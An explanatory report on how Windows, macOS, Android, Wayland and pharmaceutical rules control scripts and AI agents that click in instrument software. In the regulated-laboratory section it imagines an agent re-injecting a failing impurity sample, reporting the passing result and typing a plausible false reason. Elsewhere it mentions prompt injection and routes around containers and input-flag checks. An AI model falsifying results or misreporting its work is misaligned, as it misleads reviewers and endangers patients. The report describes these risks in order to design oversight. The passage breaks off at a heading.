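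In October 2025, Microsoft announced a different arrangement for AI agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs, runs under its own account instead of the user's, so Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. The agent works in an "agent workspace", which has its own desktop and limited access to what the user is doing. The user can authorize and monitor the agent's actions and take over from it.

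The workspace runs in a separate Windows session, which leads to a known issue in the preview. When users try to shut down the PC during an active Copilot conversation, Windows may warn them that someone else is still using it.

Microsoft states that the workspace rests on recognized security boundaries that the company will defend, meaning it intends to fix flaws that let an agent cross them. This makes the separation stronger than a setting in the agent's own software. The separation also protects the user's other programs, because an agent in one session cannot click in another session's windows.

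### What the agent's account can reach

According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the preview feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Turning it on enables it for every user of the PC, so a laboratory cannot enable it for only one trained technician.

The agent has little access to the user's personal folders other than Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave the agent access to all six. Since December 2025, Windows has by default asked the user when an agent requests access to them. The user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice applies to all six folders together.

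Many instrument control programs save results in a folder directly on the drive, such as `C:\Data`, so that every technician can use them. Agent accounts can reach any folder that is open to all authenticated users, so "Never allow" would not protect results in such a folder. An administrator would have to change the permissions on the folder itself.

An agent can also use any program unless the laboratory installed it only for particular users. If the maker supplies calibration as a separate program, an administrator could install it only for the service engineer and leave the agent with the measurement program. If calibration is a panel in the measurement program, the agent can reach it.

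Connectors, which are small servers that give an agent access to a program or its data, could allow finer control. The user can enable the ones each agent needs on that agent's settings page. An instrument maker could write a connector that starts measurements but has no command for calibration. The connector would restrict the agent only if the agent could not also open the control program and click its buttons.

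Microsoft's principles for agents require least privilege, and an agent may not have more rights than its user. They also call for logs of the agent's activities and a tamper-evident record that Windows can use to verify those activities. Microsoft has introduced an Agent ID, separate from the user's, so that organizations can audit what an agent does. This helps show who acted, but Windows would not normally record what each click did inside a program. A Windows log might show that the agent's account opened the microscope program at 3:10, but not that a click two minutes later switched on the beam. A regulated laboratory needs the instrument software to supply that detail for its audit trail.

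Microsoft also warns that prompt injection could lead an agent to leak data or install malware. A separate account limits what such an attack can reach, but it does not protect the settings in the instrument program that the agent operates.

### One instrument and two sessions

The workspace is designed for a user and an agent to work at the same time on separate desktops. They can edit different spreadsheets this way, but on a microscope they would have to share one beam and one stage.

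Suppose a technician has the microscope program open and asks an agent to photograph the remaining samples. The agent cannot use the open window because it belongs to the technician's session, so it would have to start a second copy in its own. Some control programs allow only one copy at a time, and many instruments accept only one connection, so the second copy may report that the instrument is busy.

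The technician could close the program and then let the agent open it. This might work well for an overnight run, when nobody else needs the microscope. But closing the program may end the connection, lose the current alignment or start a shutdown routine. In the morning, the agent would have to close its copy before the technician could open the program in the usual session.

Other problems depend on the software:

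- Some licenses are valid for one named user, and some license systems refuse to run in a second session.
- A program may keep calibration files or preferences in the user's personal folder, where the agent's account cannot read them. The agent would then start with default settings, perhaps without any warning.
- A program that needs administrator rights does not fit Microsoft's principles, because the agent would need more rights than an ordinary technician has.

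A laboratory can test all of this in an afternoon by running the control program from a second ordinary account. If the program fails to start, connect or load the right calibration there, it will probably fail for an agent too.

The microscope computers that still run Windows XP have neither agent accounts nor UIPI, which first appeared in Vista. On these machines, any program on the desktop can send messages to the control software, even if that software runs as administrator.

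### Where Microsoft's approach stands in late 2026

Microsoft began gradually rolling out the workspace to members of its Windows testing program in November 2025. In 2026, it added a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which restricts what an agent or the code it writes can use. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two forms of isolation that matter for instruments.

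Process isolation keeps the agent in the user's session but limits what it can access, according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*. The agent could therefore share a session with an open instrument program. GitHub Copilot's command-line version already uses process isolation to confine the code it generates.

Session isolation puts the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft lists input injection among the attacks this is meant to reduce. The first release, however, was to support only non-interactive sessions, which suit background work but not clicking through a control program. In its notes on the June preview, Microsoft classed session isolation as experimental, said it required a test version of Windows, and warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently",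 partly because some policies allowed too much.

MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may edit the website's files and read the server's configuration, but the container stops it from changing that configuration, even if doing so would be the quickest way to finish. The agent cannot change the policy to give itself more access.

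The same rule could protect the plate reader whose wavelengths are in separate protocol files, with a policy that lets the agent read those files but not change them. But as with Copilot's sandbox, the agent might still change the wavelength by clicking in the maker's program, which runs outside the container.

In the preview notes, Microsoft also mentions controls for the clipboard, the display and GUI access. These could keep an agent away from the screen, but Microsoft describes none that would allow one button and block another.

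In October, Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that administrators would "soon" be able to manage process containers centrally through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organization's PCs. Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, described policies for this on November 20. The October announcement also said that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, would "soon" help distinguish agents from users.

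MXC works only with agents whose developers have added support for it. According to Millward, these include GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, with Simular and Anthropic's Claude Code due to follow. An AutoIt script that a technician starts from the desktop does not automatically run in a container.

Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, expects organizations to need new governance processes and stronger identity management. A company with an IT department may be able to manage this, but it is harder for a small laboratory that keeps its instrument PC off the network because the PC is too old to update safely.

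### Can Windows recognize a simulated click?

A script running in the technician's own session acts under the technician's name, but a laboratory could try to recognize the script's clicks by the flag Windows sets on injected input. A second flag shows whether the input came from a program at a lower integrity level.

An instrument maker could use this to protect a single control, which UIPI cannot do. For example, the microscope program could reject a marked click on the beam switch but accept one on Save. The program tracks which panel is open, so it could distinguish between two buttons at the same coordinates.

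The rule need not block technicians who use an on-screen keyboard or voice control. The Windows function GetCurrentInputMessageSource reports input from a uiAccess program as hardware input, so approved accessibility tools would pass. A laboratory's own script would also pass if the laboratory had signed and installed it in the same way.

Posted messages and UI Automation calls do not carry the mark, so the microscope program would have to check for them separately.

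Input from a separate physical device that acts as a mouse or keyboard looks to the operating system like input from a person. A mark on a click can therefore show that software sent it, but an unmarked click did not necessarily come from a person. This applies to any rule that depends on detecting simulated input, whether it blocks a button, prompts for confirmation or determines whose name is logged.

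The mark is still useful against accidents. It could stop a forgotten script from switching on the beam, or help a technician identify clicks from last night's run. To stop someone who wants to get around the rule, the laboratory would have to control who can reach the PC and its ports, or set the limit in the instrument, where it applies to every click.

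## macOS: permission to control other apps, one app at a time

On a Mac, an ordinary program cannot click in another program's window until the user gives it permission. Windows requires no such permission between programs at the same privilege level. A laboratory's Macs therefore have a list of the programs allowed to click in others, which its Windows PCs lack. But up to macOS 27.2, a program on that list could operate almost anything on the computer.

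Apple's next update, macOS 27.3, will let users choose which apps an automation tool may control. This gives them more precise control over simulated input than Windows offers, but few laboratories will soon use it on an instrument because most instrument software runs on Windows.

### One consent for the whole Mac

Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* describes the principle behind these permissions: users should have transparency, consent and control over what apps do with their data. Since version 10.15, macOS has enforced this by requiring apps to get the user's consent before opening files in places such as the Documents folder and network drives.

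One Mac app can control another in two main ways. It can send named commands through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, if the other app supports them. Since 2018, macOS has asked for separate consent to this for each pair of apps. The controlling app can also press the other app's buttons through the accessibility interface or simulated input, which works even if the other app has no commands. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists the permissions for these two methods separately, as "Automation" and "Accessibility".

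The Accessibility permission was much broader. Until 2013, one checkbox let every program on the Mac control the interface. After that, users had to approve each program individually, but they still could not limit which apps it controlled.

In macOS 27.2, the broad permission is a single switch called Device Control and Data Access. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's description of what the switch allows, including sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. A technician who wants a script to press Start in one program has to allow all of this.

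### Apple's two notices

Apple first announced a change to a different permission, Full Disk Access, which lets an app read nearly all the files on a Mac, including other apps' messages and email. On October 2, 2026, Apple told developers that users would soon be able to grant this access only through "very explicit user action". *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that the risks of such access would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

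MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) links the announcement to privacy concerns about always-on agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A journalist had reported that Muse read private messages without permission, though Moren thinks it is unclear how.

Apple also described Full Disk Access as a way to let backup apps work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called this "nonsense" and listed app launchers, a newsreader and a football game among the apps that had been granted the permission on Voorhees's own computer. Voorhees agreed with Apple about the risk from agents but worried that the company would block other useful tools.

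On November 16, with the second test version of macOS 27.3, Apple extended the plan to cover controlling other apps. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer notice, under which Device Control and Data Access become separate settings.

The first, Accessibility, is for assistive tools such as screen readers. Their developers can request an entitlement, a right that Apple grants to a particular app and that macOS checks in the app's digital signature. A new user of an entitled tool allows or refuses access, as before. According to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), known apps keep their old behavior for now even without an entitlement.

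The second, System & App Protection Override, is for automation tools, including AI agents. The user adds a tool to the list and chooses one of two settings. "Choose Apps" limits the tool to the apps the user selects, so it might control Mail but not Messages. "Override System Protections" gives it control of the whole Mac. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that a tool with this wider access can also see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke.

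The user can also require a tool to request permission each time it needs access. An indicator appears in the menu bar while a tool is controlling another app through this setting.

Apple's stated reason in November was that users should understand, before granting such access, that it puts all the data on their Mac at risk (notice quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*).

Apple has nearly finished macOS 27.3 but has not yet released the final version. It released a third public beta on December 1 (MacRumors, *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available*, 2026). On December 7 it issued a release candidate, which becomes the final version unless testers find a serious fault (Levytam, *Apple Releases macOS 27.3 Golden Gate Release Candidate*, 2026).

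### Why Apple cannot simply close the route

A blind technician may run an analyzer with a screen reader, which reads out the name of each button and presses the one the technician chooses. Someone who cannot use a mouse may work with one or two large physical switches. Software highlights the on-screen controls in turn, and the person presses a switch when the highlight reaches the right one. Voice control tools match a spoken word to a button's label.

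These tools all rely on the same accessibility interface as automation scripts. If Apple removed it, many disabled people could no longer use their computers, and a laboratory worker might lose their only way to run an instrument.

A request to press a button looks the same whether a blind person or a script makes it, so Apple's new settings classify programs rather than requests. An approved assistive tool can still do as much as before. In the second beta, Tsai found that the Accessibility setting's text still described apps that could "control apps as if they were you".

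Sorting programs by purpose also disadvantages some people who use general automation tools for accessibility. A technician with a hand injury might use such a tool to replace a painful series of clicks. If the tool's developer doesn't qualify for an entitlement meant for assistive technology, the technician would have to get through the warnings designed for AI agents.

### Complaints from testers and developers

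Early testers complained most about the indicator. Pogorelec reports that several found no way to dismiss it, and one wanted to hide it for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. Zac Hall of 9to5Mac has since published a typed command that turns it off. But a user who hides the indicator because of a window manager will also not see it when an agent takes control. In a shared laboratory, the indicator could show a technician arriving in the morning that last night's script is still running.

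Permissions granted before the update stay in force, which is another weakness. An agent that received control of the whole Mac in October keeps it, and its user may never see the new choice. Revoking every permission would have immediately stopped many working setups, possibly including some that disabled people depend on. A laboratory can remove old permissions itself, but only if somebody checks the list for them.

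Developers of small tools have more work to do. In the second beta, Tsai found that an app could not specify the folders it needed or check which ones the user had allowed. Its developer had to write instructions telling users to find the app in the settings and make the right choices. Apple had also stopped letting users drag an app into the list. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubted that developers would test their apps with every combination of permissions a user might choose.

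Apple has since addressed part of this complaint. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. The prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. This helps with files, but an automation tool needs a separate permission to control other apps.

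The developer Peter Steinberger objected that Apple had added more alerts when people had asked for fewer so that agents could work without constant supervision. He could not leave an agent unattended even on a Mac with no data to protect. A laboratory could have the same problem with a computer dedicated to running an instrument at night. Choosing the permitted apps in advance would avoid repeated alerts about controlling them, but not alerts about other permissions the agent turns out to need.

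Viticci thinks people may be more willing to use agents now that the new settings let them confine an agent they don't fully trust. Viticci also has some sympathy with the complaint that Apple's own Siri AI has an advantage over competitors, because it has similarly wide access without going through the same approval process. John Gruber, a longtime writer on Apple, thought the design was clearer than the old one and gave users more control.

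### Do people read permission prompts?

These permissions depend on users making a real choice. Viticci expects experienced users to "happily click through" the new warnings. Moren, by contrast, describes going from granting permissions freely to refusing them unless the reason is clear, but concedes that this is hardly typical.

Research on phone users suggests that many people pay little attention to permission screens. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it, and only 3% of people in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android has since replaced that screen with requests that appear while an app is running, so the figures do not apply directly to macOS 27.3, but they show that a screen can list every permission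 correctly and still inform very few people.

Warnings can work better than that. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate and 70% of Chrome's. The designs differed in several ways, and Firefox also saved a user's exceptions by default, so its users probably saw the same warning less often.

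Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate does not by itself show carelessness. But someone who has correctly pressed Yes 50 times may not read the next prompt closely.

Apple's two ways to limit a tool therefore differ in how often they need the user's attention. Choosing the permitted apps takes one careful decision, perhaps with a colleague's help. Asking every time produces a stream of similar prompts, so it suits a tool used once a month better than a script that runs all day.

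### Android: abuse of the accessibility service

Android's accessibility services can read the screen and operate other apps, and criminals have used them heavily. They typically trick people into turning on a malicious app's accessibility service, perhaps by disguising the app as a video player or an update. The app can then read login codes, press buttons in a banking app and grant itself more permissions.

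Google has responded with several restrictions. Since Android 13, released in 2022, a user who installs an app from outside an app store must open the app's settings and allow "restricted settings" before turning on its accessibility service. Malware developers soon got round this by making their installers behave like an app store. On Google Play, developers must declare why they use the accessibility interface, and they may label an app an accessibility tool only if it mainly helps disabled people.

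Google tested a stricter rule than Apple's in a beta version of Android 17 in early 2026. When a user turns on Advanced Protection, an optional mode for people at higher risk, only apps labeled as accessibility tools can use the accessibility interface. This blocks automation apps, which macOS still lets the user approve.

Since Android 14, an app's developer can also mark a single button or field as sensitive. Screen readers and other labeled accessibility tools can still use it, but other accessibility services cannot. If an instrument had an Android app, its maker could mark the beam switch as sensitive and leave the Save button open to automation. However, the maker has to decide which buttons to mark, and the protection relies on Google to catch apps that falsely label themselves as accessibility tools.

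### Wayland: asking through the desktop

Many Linux computers used to run X11, a display system that let any program watch the keyboard and send input to any other program. Its replacement, Wayland, doesn't let ordinary programs do either. A central program, the compositor, passes each key press and click only to the window that should receive it.

A program such as a remote support tool can request control of the desktop through a "portal". The desktop then prompts the user to allow control of the keyboard, the pointer or a touchscreen. If the user agrees, the program can send input until the session ends, and some desktops can save the decision. The permission covers the devices, not particular target apps, so a program that controls the pointer can click in any window.

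The protection also depends on the desktop. Some compositors let programs create a virtual keyboard or pointer without asking. Older programs that run through Wayland's X11 compatibility layer can still send input to one another. A program with sufficient rights can create a virtual device in the Linux kernel, and the compositor treats the device's input like hardware input.

Linux screen readers use a separate accessibility interface that Wayland does not control. An ordinary script can often use the same interface to press a labeled button without going through the portal. Wayland also caused trouble for disabled users by blocking direct access to the keyboard, which the Orca screen reader needed to detect its shortcuts. GNOME desktop developers had to build a new interface for those shortcuts, which they added in 2025.

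The systems differ most in what they can refuse:

| System | What an automation tool needs | Smallest thing it can be denied |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, ordinary session | Nothing, if the target has no higher privilege | All input to a program with higher privilege |
| macOS up to 27.2 | One consent from the user | Control of all other apps |
| macOS 27.3 | Consent, with a choice of apps | Control of one app |
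| Android | The user turns on its accessibility service | One button, if the app's developer marks it |
| Wayland with a portal | Consent through the desktop | The keyboard, pointer or touchscreen |

### An instrument program with one permission

Suppose the control software for the electron microscope described earlier has a Mac version. A technician installs an AI agent and uses "Choose Apps" to let it control only that software.

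Granting permission one app at a time protects the rest of the Mac fairly well, because an instruction hidden in a sample name cannot make the agent click in Mail. The same approach suits scripts like the one Carvalho wrote to join an autosampler and an analyzer. The laboratory could let the script control only the programs for those two instruments, a limit that an ordinary Windows session cannot impose.

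Like Copilot's approval for each app, however, the macOS permission covers the whole microscope program. macOS checks only which app is making the request and which app it would control, so an agent that may press Save may also press the beam switch. The option to ask each time does not help, because the user is still asked only whether the agent may control the microscope program.

The permission also doesn't necessarily distinguish one script from another. If a technician runs scripts from Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, macOS normally attaches the permission to Terminal. A tested script that exports images and an untested one that moves the stage would then have the same access. Packaging each script as its own app would allow separate permissions, but would take extra work whenever a script changes.

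A laboratory with many Macs may want its IT department, rather than each technician, to make these choices. Organizations could previously grant the Accessibility permission remotely with a configuration profile. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that macOS 27.0 removed this ability and that a newer management system replaces it. A laboratory that relied on the old profile has to move its settings to the newer system before new Macs can run its automation.

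Limiting an agent to certain apps also gives little protection if a permitted app can control something else. Many researchers use a remote desktop program on their Mac to operate a Windows instrument PC. macOS treats the remote desktop program as a single app and doesn't distinguish between the Windows programs shown in its window. An agent with permission to control that app can do whatever the researcher's login allows on the Windows PC, including opening the instrument software, changing its settings and deleting its data.

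## Rules for regulated laboratories: whose action a simulated click counts as

A laboratory that tests medicines for sale has to show who did each step of a test. If an impurity result changed at 2:10 a.m., an inspector may ask who changed it and why. The instrument software records the name on the account, so it lists the analyst even if a script or an AI agent did the clicking.

In the United States, the main rule on electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. It sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. The European counterpart is Annex 11, which regulators are rewriting while they develop their first rules on AI in medicine manufacturing.

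### What Part 11 requires

Suppose an analyst logs in to the software of a liquid chromatograph that tests a drug for impurities, and starts an AutoIt script before going home. The script injects each sample, recalculates some results with different settings and exports a report. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the government's online text of Part 11, lists the controls a company needs on a system like this one:

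| Control in section 11.10 | How it applies to the script |
|---|---|
| (a) Validation, meaning evidence that the system works accurately and consistently | The laboratory has to test the script as well as the maker's software, since both affect the result |
| (d) Access for authorized individuals only | The script gets in on the analyst's authorization |
| (e) A secure, time-stamped audit trail of operator entries and actions | The times are right, but the name belongs to someone who was at home |
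| (f) Checks on the order of steps, as appropriate | If the instrument software has such checks, they hold for a script as they do for a person |
| (g) Authority checks on each operation | The script passes every check that the analyst would pass |
| (h) Checks on the source of an instruction, as appropriate | The instruction comes from the right PC |

Compliance is most doubtful for the audit trail, although a laboratory could argue that its audit trail meets the literal wording of the rule. Paragraph (e) requires the date and time of operator entries and does not mention a name. But a record that attributes a script's work to a person is hard to reconcile with section 11.10's general aim of ensuring that records are authentic.

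Paragraph (h) gives a terminal as its example of a source to check. It also covers the source of an "operational instruction", which is broad enough to include the program that sent a click. An instrument maker could use the flag that Windows puts on injected input as a partial check. The words "as appropriate" allow a company to decide that it doesn't need such a check.

### When the script types the password

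Instrument software often requires an electronic signature when an analyst approves a result. Unless the signature uses biometrics, Part 11 requires at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Someone who signs several records in one sitting must enter all the components for the first signature and, for each later one, at least one component that only they can use. A script that signs therefore needs the analyst's password.

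Only the genuine owner may use a signature, and the system must prevent anyone else from using it without a second person's help. A password stored as readable text in a script fails this test, because a colleague who opens the file can sign alone. Encrypting the password helps less than it seems to if the colleague can still start the script.

A laboratory could argue that the script is only the analyst's tool, but this argument is weak when the signature stands for a review. Part 11 defines an electronic signature as symbols "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual", and an analyst might authorize a script to apply them. However, the signed record must state what the signature means, and the analyst cannot have reviewed a result that did not exist when they left the building. Part 11 also requires controls that stop signers from readily disowning their records, and the analyst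 could easily disown this one if a door log showed that they went home at six.

The simplest solution is for the script to stop before the signature. The analyst then reviews the night's results in the morning and signs them in person.

### A shared login in Illinois

FDA's warning letter *Ava Inc* (2026) describes a company whose records could not identify who did the work. FDA inspected Ava's drug factory in Willowbrook, Illinois, in October 2025. Staff shared one username and password on the liquid chromatography equipment that tested drugs for impurities. Analysts had administrator rights, so they could change and delete data. The inspectors found deleted test sequences from another instrument in the recycle bin.

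The audit trail of an infrared spectrometer had no entries from September 23 to 30, although the usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it that week. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed. Ava also had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails.

Ava blamed an employee for deleting files against procedure, and a software update for letting users bypass the access restrictions. FDA found the response inadequate. It required an independent assessment of every laboratory computer system, including whether each one had unique usernames and passwords. Ava also had to list the privileges of each role, explain how it would keep administrator rights away from the people who run tests, and supply its procedures for reviewing audit trails.

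FDA based the letter's findings on its manufacturing rules, not on Part 11. The letter does not mention scripts, but those rules would apply equally to a laboratory that automates its tests. FDA told Ava to ensure its records were "attributable", among other qualities, and referred the company to FDA's guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*.

In that guidance, from 2018, FDA explains that a shared login cannot identify an individual and so does not meet the manufacturing rules. Staff may share a read-only account. FDA also suggests giving the administrator role to someone who is not responsible for the content of the records. The guidance is not binding, but the letter to Ava shows that FDA pressed the same points in an inspection.

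### Giving the script its own account

A laboratory could give the script its own account in the instrument software, with the right to inject samples and export results but not to recalculate or delete them. The authority checks would then restrict the script more tightly than the analyst, and the audit trail would record their actions separately. Microsoft's agent accounts don't achieve this alone, because an instrument program with its own list of users still records actions under whichever of those users is logged in to it.

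Part 11 refers to authorized "individuals", so the laboratory would also need to make a named person responsible for the account. It should record who started each run and which version of the script ran. If three analysts can start the script and nothing shows which of them did, the account is another shared login.

The script's account could not sign anything. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, whose identity the company has verified beforehand.

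### Europe's draft of Annex 11

Annex 11 covers the computer systems that companies use to manufacture medicines and their active substances. European regulators put a revised version out for consultation from July 7 to October 7, 2025, together with a new Annex 22 on AI. They drafted both with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicine inspectorates.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* is stricter than Part 11 about identifying users. Every user should have a unique, personal account, and sharing an account violates data integrity unless the account is read-only. The audit trail should record who made a change, when, and the old and new values, and the software should prompt the user for the reason for the change. The draft also adopts the principle of least privilege.

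The draft's sections on accounts, audit trails and signatures contain no rule for automated users. The audit trail must log "all manual user interactions". A simulated click is not manual, but software that cannot distinguish it from a manual click will log it as one. A script's account is also not a personal account. The best argument for allowing such an account is a general clause that accepts alternative practices if the company has proved that they give at least the same level of control.

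Two other clauses would cause trouble for a script that runs overnight in an analyst's session:

- The software should log users out after a period of inactivity, and users should not be able to turn this off. The logout could stop the script in the middle of a batch. If the software counts simulated clicks as activity, the script could instead keep the session open all night.
- Only users with the right privileges should acknowledge a critical alarm, and they should add a comment explaining why. Acknowledging it confirms that someone has seen the alarm and will act on it. A script that presses OK at every warning would put a false confirmation in the log under the analyst's name.

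Neither annex is final. The work plan of the inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for both, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described them as works in progress on November 25. Until the new Annex 11 takes effect, companies must follow the 2011 version, which already calls for systems that record the identity of operators who enter, change or delete data.

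### An AI agent under the same login

An agent in the analyst's session raises the same compliance problems as a script and makes the provisions on validation and change control harder to meet. Validation has to show consistent performance, but an agent may handle the same screen differently from one night to the next. The supplier may also change the model after the laboratory has tested it. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a company cannot manage changes to a hosted model if it cannot see them.

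More seriously, the audit trail could also show an analyst replacing a failing result with a passing one when an agent had done it under the analyst's login. Suppose the limit for an impurity is 0.10% and a sample comes out at 0.11%. An agent trying to finish the batch might inject the sample again, get 0.09% and report that. Ava's analysts did something similar when they ran trial injections, and in one case a result outside the specification went unreported while a later, passing result was recorded.

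The software's prompt for a reason would not settle the matter. An agent could type "air bubble in first injection", and the reviewer could not tell whether that was the real reason. Drapeau notes that a model can give a plausible explanation of an answer that does not describe how the model reached it. With a separate log of the agent's requests, such as the one in the Toronto system described below, the reviewer could at least tell the agent's actions from the analyst's.

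PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would keep such an agent out of this work. In "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only AI models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes large language models by name, so today's computer-use agents could not run or report the tests that decide whether a batch goes on sale. Companies could use these agents in less critical work, provided that qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

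According to Drapeau, the draft never uses the word "agent". The exclusion covers an agent built on a language model because of the model inside it. A person explicitly programs an ordinary AutoIt script, so the exclusion does not cover it and only Annex 11 would apply. A laboratory might therefore be able to use a script that a model wrote and a person validated, though the draft does not address this case.

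EMA may relax the exclusion. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* acknowledges support for allowing generative AI. The agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, to collect evidence on guardrails. It asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

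Drapeau expects a person to remain accountable whatever EMA decides, and cites a second FDA warning letter, sent on April 2, 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write drug specifications and production records. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that it apparently used these documents without further review. FDA held the company responsible for them. The case involved documents rather than instruments, but an analyst who signs for an agent's overnight run would be responsible in much the same way.

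Checking each run may not be enough, either. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that sorted a drug company's quality problems by risk. Staff approved every classification, each of which looked reasonable by itself. The company had to compare several months of results before it noticed that the tool never rated any problem at one site as high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a different kind of factory and was missing the serious cases. A morning review could miss an agent's slight bias toward passing results in the same way.

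### Consistent work and correct names

Scripts can make regulated work more reliable. Under the draft of Annex 11, a validated interface is preferable to copying by hand when critical data has to move from an instrument to another system. A tested script won't type 0.19 for 0.91, although the laboratory must verify that it puts each value in the right field. A script also handles every sample the same way, as the Biohub's gating routine did. A script that always reported every injection would have removed the discretion that Ava's analysts used.

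But when a script goes wrong, an investigator needs to know that the script was responsible. Suppose four analysts run the same script under their own logins, and a timing fault enters some results beside the wrong samples. The audit trail would show four people making apparently unrelated mistakes, and the company might retrain all four and leave the script running. If the script had its own account, one search would list every batch it had processed.

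The case for automation therefore supports using validated scripts, but not running them under a person's name. Giving the script a separate account keeps the consistency of automation and lets the record attribute its actions correctly, though it requires some administration and perhaps another software license.

### What the rules leave open

These rules make a company responsible for having controls, but they don't block clicks themselves. The instrument software or the operating system has to do that. Inspectors usually arrive after the clicks have been made, and at Ava the test sequences were already in the recycle bin when they came.

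Under the draft, companies should disable the USB ports on critical computers except for devices they need, such as a keyboard or mouse. This would still leave a way in for simulated input, because a small device that identifies itself to the PC as a mouse could use the port left enabled for the real one.

Many laboratories fall outside these rules. Part 11 applies to records that FDA regulations require and to electronic records that companies submit to the agency under the main US drug and health laws. The European annexes apply to the manufacture of medicines. A university group that measures carbon in soil or sorts cells for basic research can normally let a script work under a student's login without breaking these rules. The group may still want to know later whether the student or the script changed a setting, but the rules don't require it to keep that record.

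## Banks and Amazon: services that refuse software using a customer's login

A technician who starts a script has agreed to its clicks, but the company that made the program being clicked may not have. Banks and Amazon have both tried to block software that customers had allowed into their accounts. Unlike most instrument makers, they run the server that receives each request, so they have more ways to refuse it.

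### Budgeting apps with the customer's password

In screen scraping, a company's software logs in to a website with a customer's password and reads or operates the pages as the customer would. A budgeting app might copy the balances from a bank's pages every night. A payment firm might fill in the bank's transfer form and ask the customer for the one-time code that confirms the transfer.

The password gives the firm far more access than it needs. An app that shows one account's balance can also read the customer's savings and mortgage, and the bank's log may show only that the customer logged in. To cut off one app, the customer has to change the password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it.

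Banks first tried to use contracts to stop outside services from logging in as their customers. German banking associations wrote terms that barred customers from entering their PINs and one-time codes with independent payment firms. In 2016, Germany's competition authority ruled that these terms illegally obstructed the banks' competitors, and it rejected the argument that security required them.

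### What the EU put in place of scraping

PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, gave customers a legal right to use such firms. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, whose main requirements have applied since September 2019, sets the technical rules. A bank must either build a "dedicated interface", which is an API for these firms, or let them use the customer pages in a way that identifies them. With an API, a balance check works like this:

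1. A national regulator authorizes or registers the firm.
2. The firm obtains a digital certificate that names the regulator and the services the firm may offer.
3. The firm presents the certificate when it connects to the bank.
4. The customer passes strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Many banks do this in their own app, so the firm never sees the password.
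5. The bank returns the balance and can record both the customer and the firm.

When a customer consents to a firm accessing their account, the bank cannot require a contract with that firm, and it may refuse access only for documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access.

For online payments, strong authentication normally produces a code valid for one amount and one payee. If the firm's software changes either, the code no longer works. A similar rule on an electron microscope would tie a technician's approval to a single voltage, so an agent could not get approval for 100 kilovolts and then set 200.

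The regulation also lets a firm go back to the customer pages when a bank's API fails, but the firm must still identify itself. A firm may presume that the API is down if five requests in a row each go unanswered for 30 seconds. Regulators can exempt a bank from providing this fallback if its API has proved reliable and firms have used it widely for at least three months.

### How well the bank APIs worked

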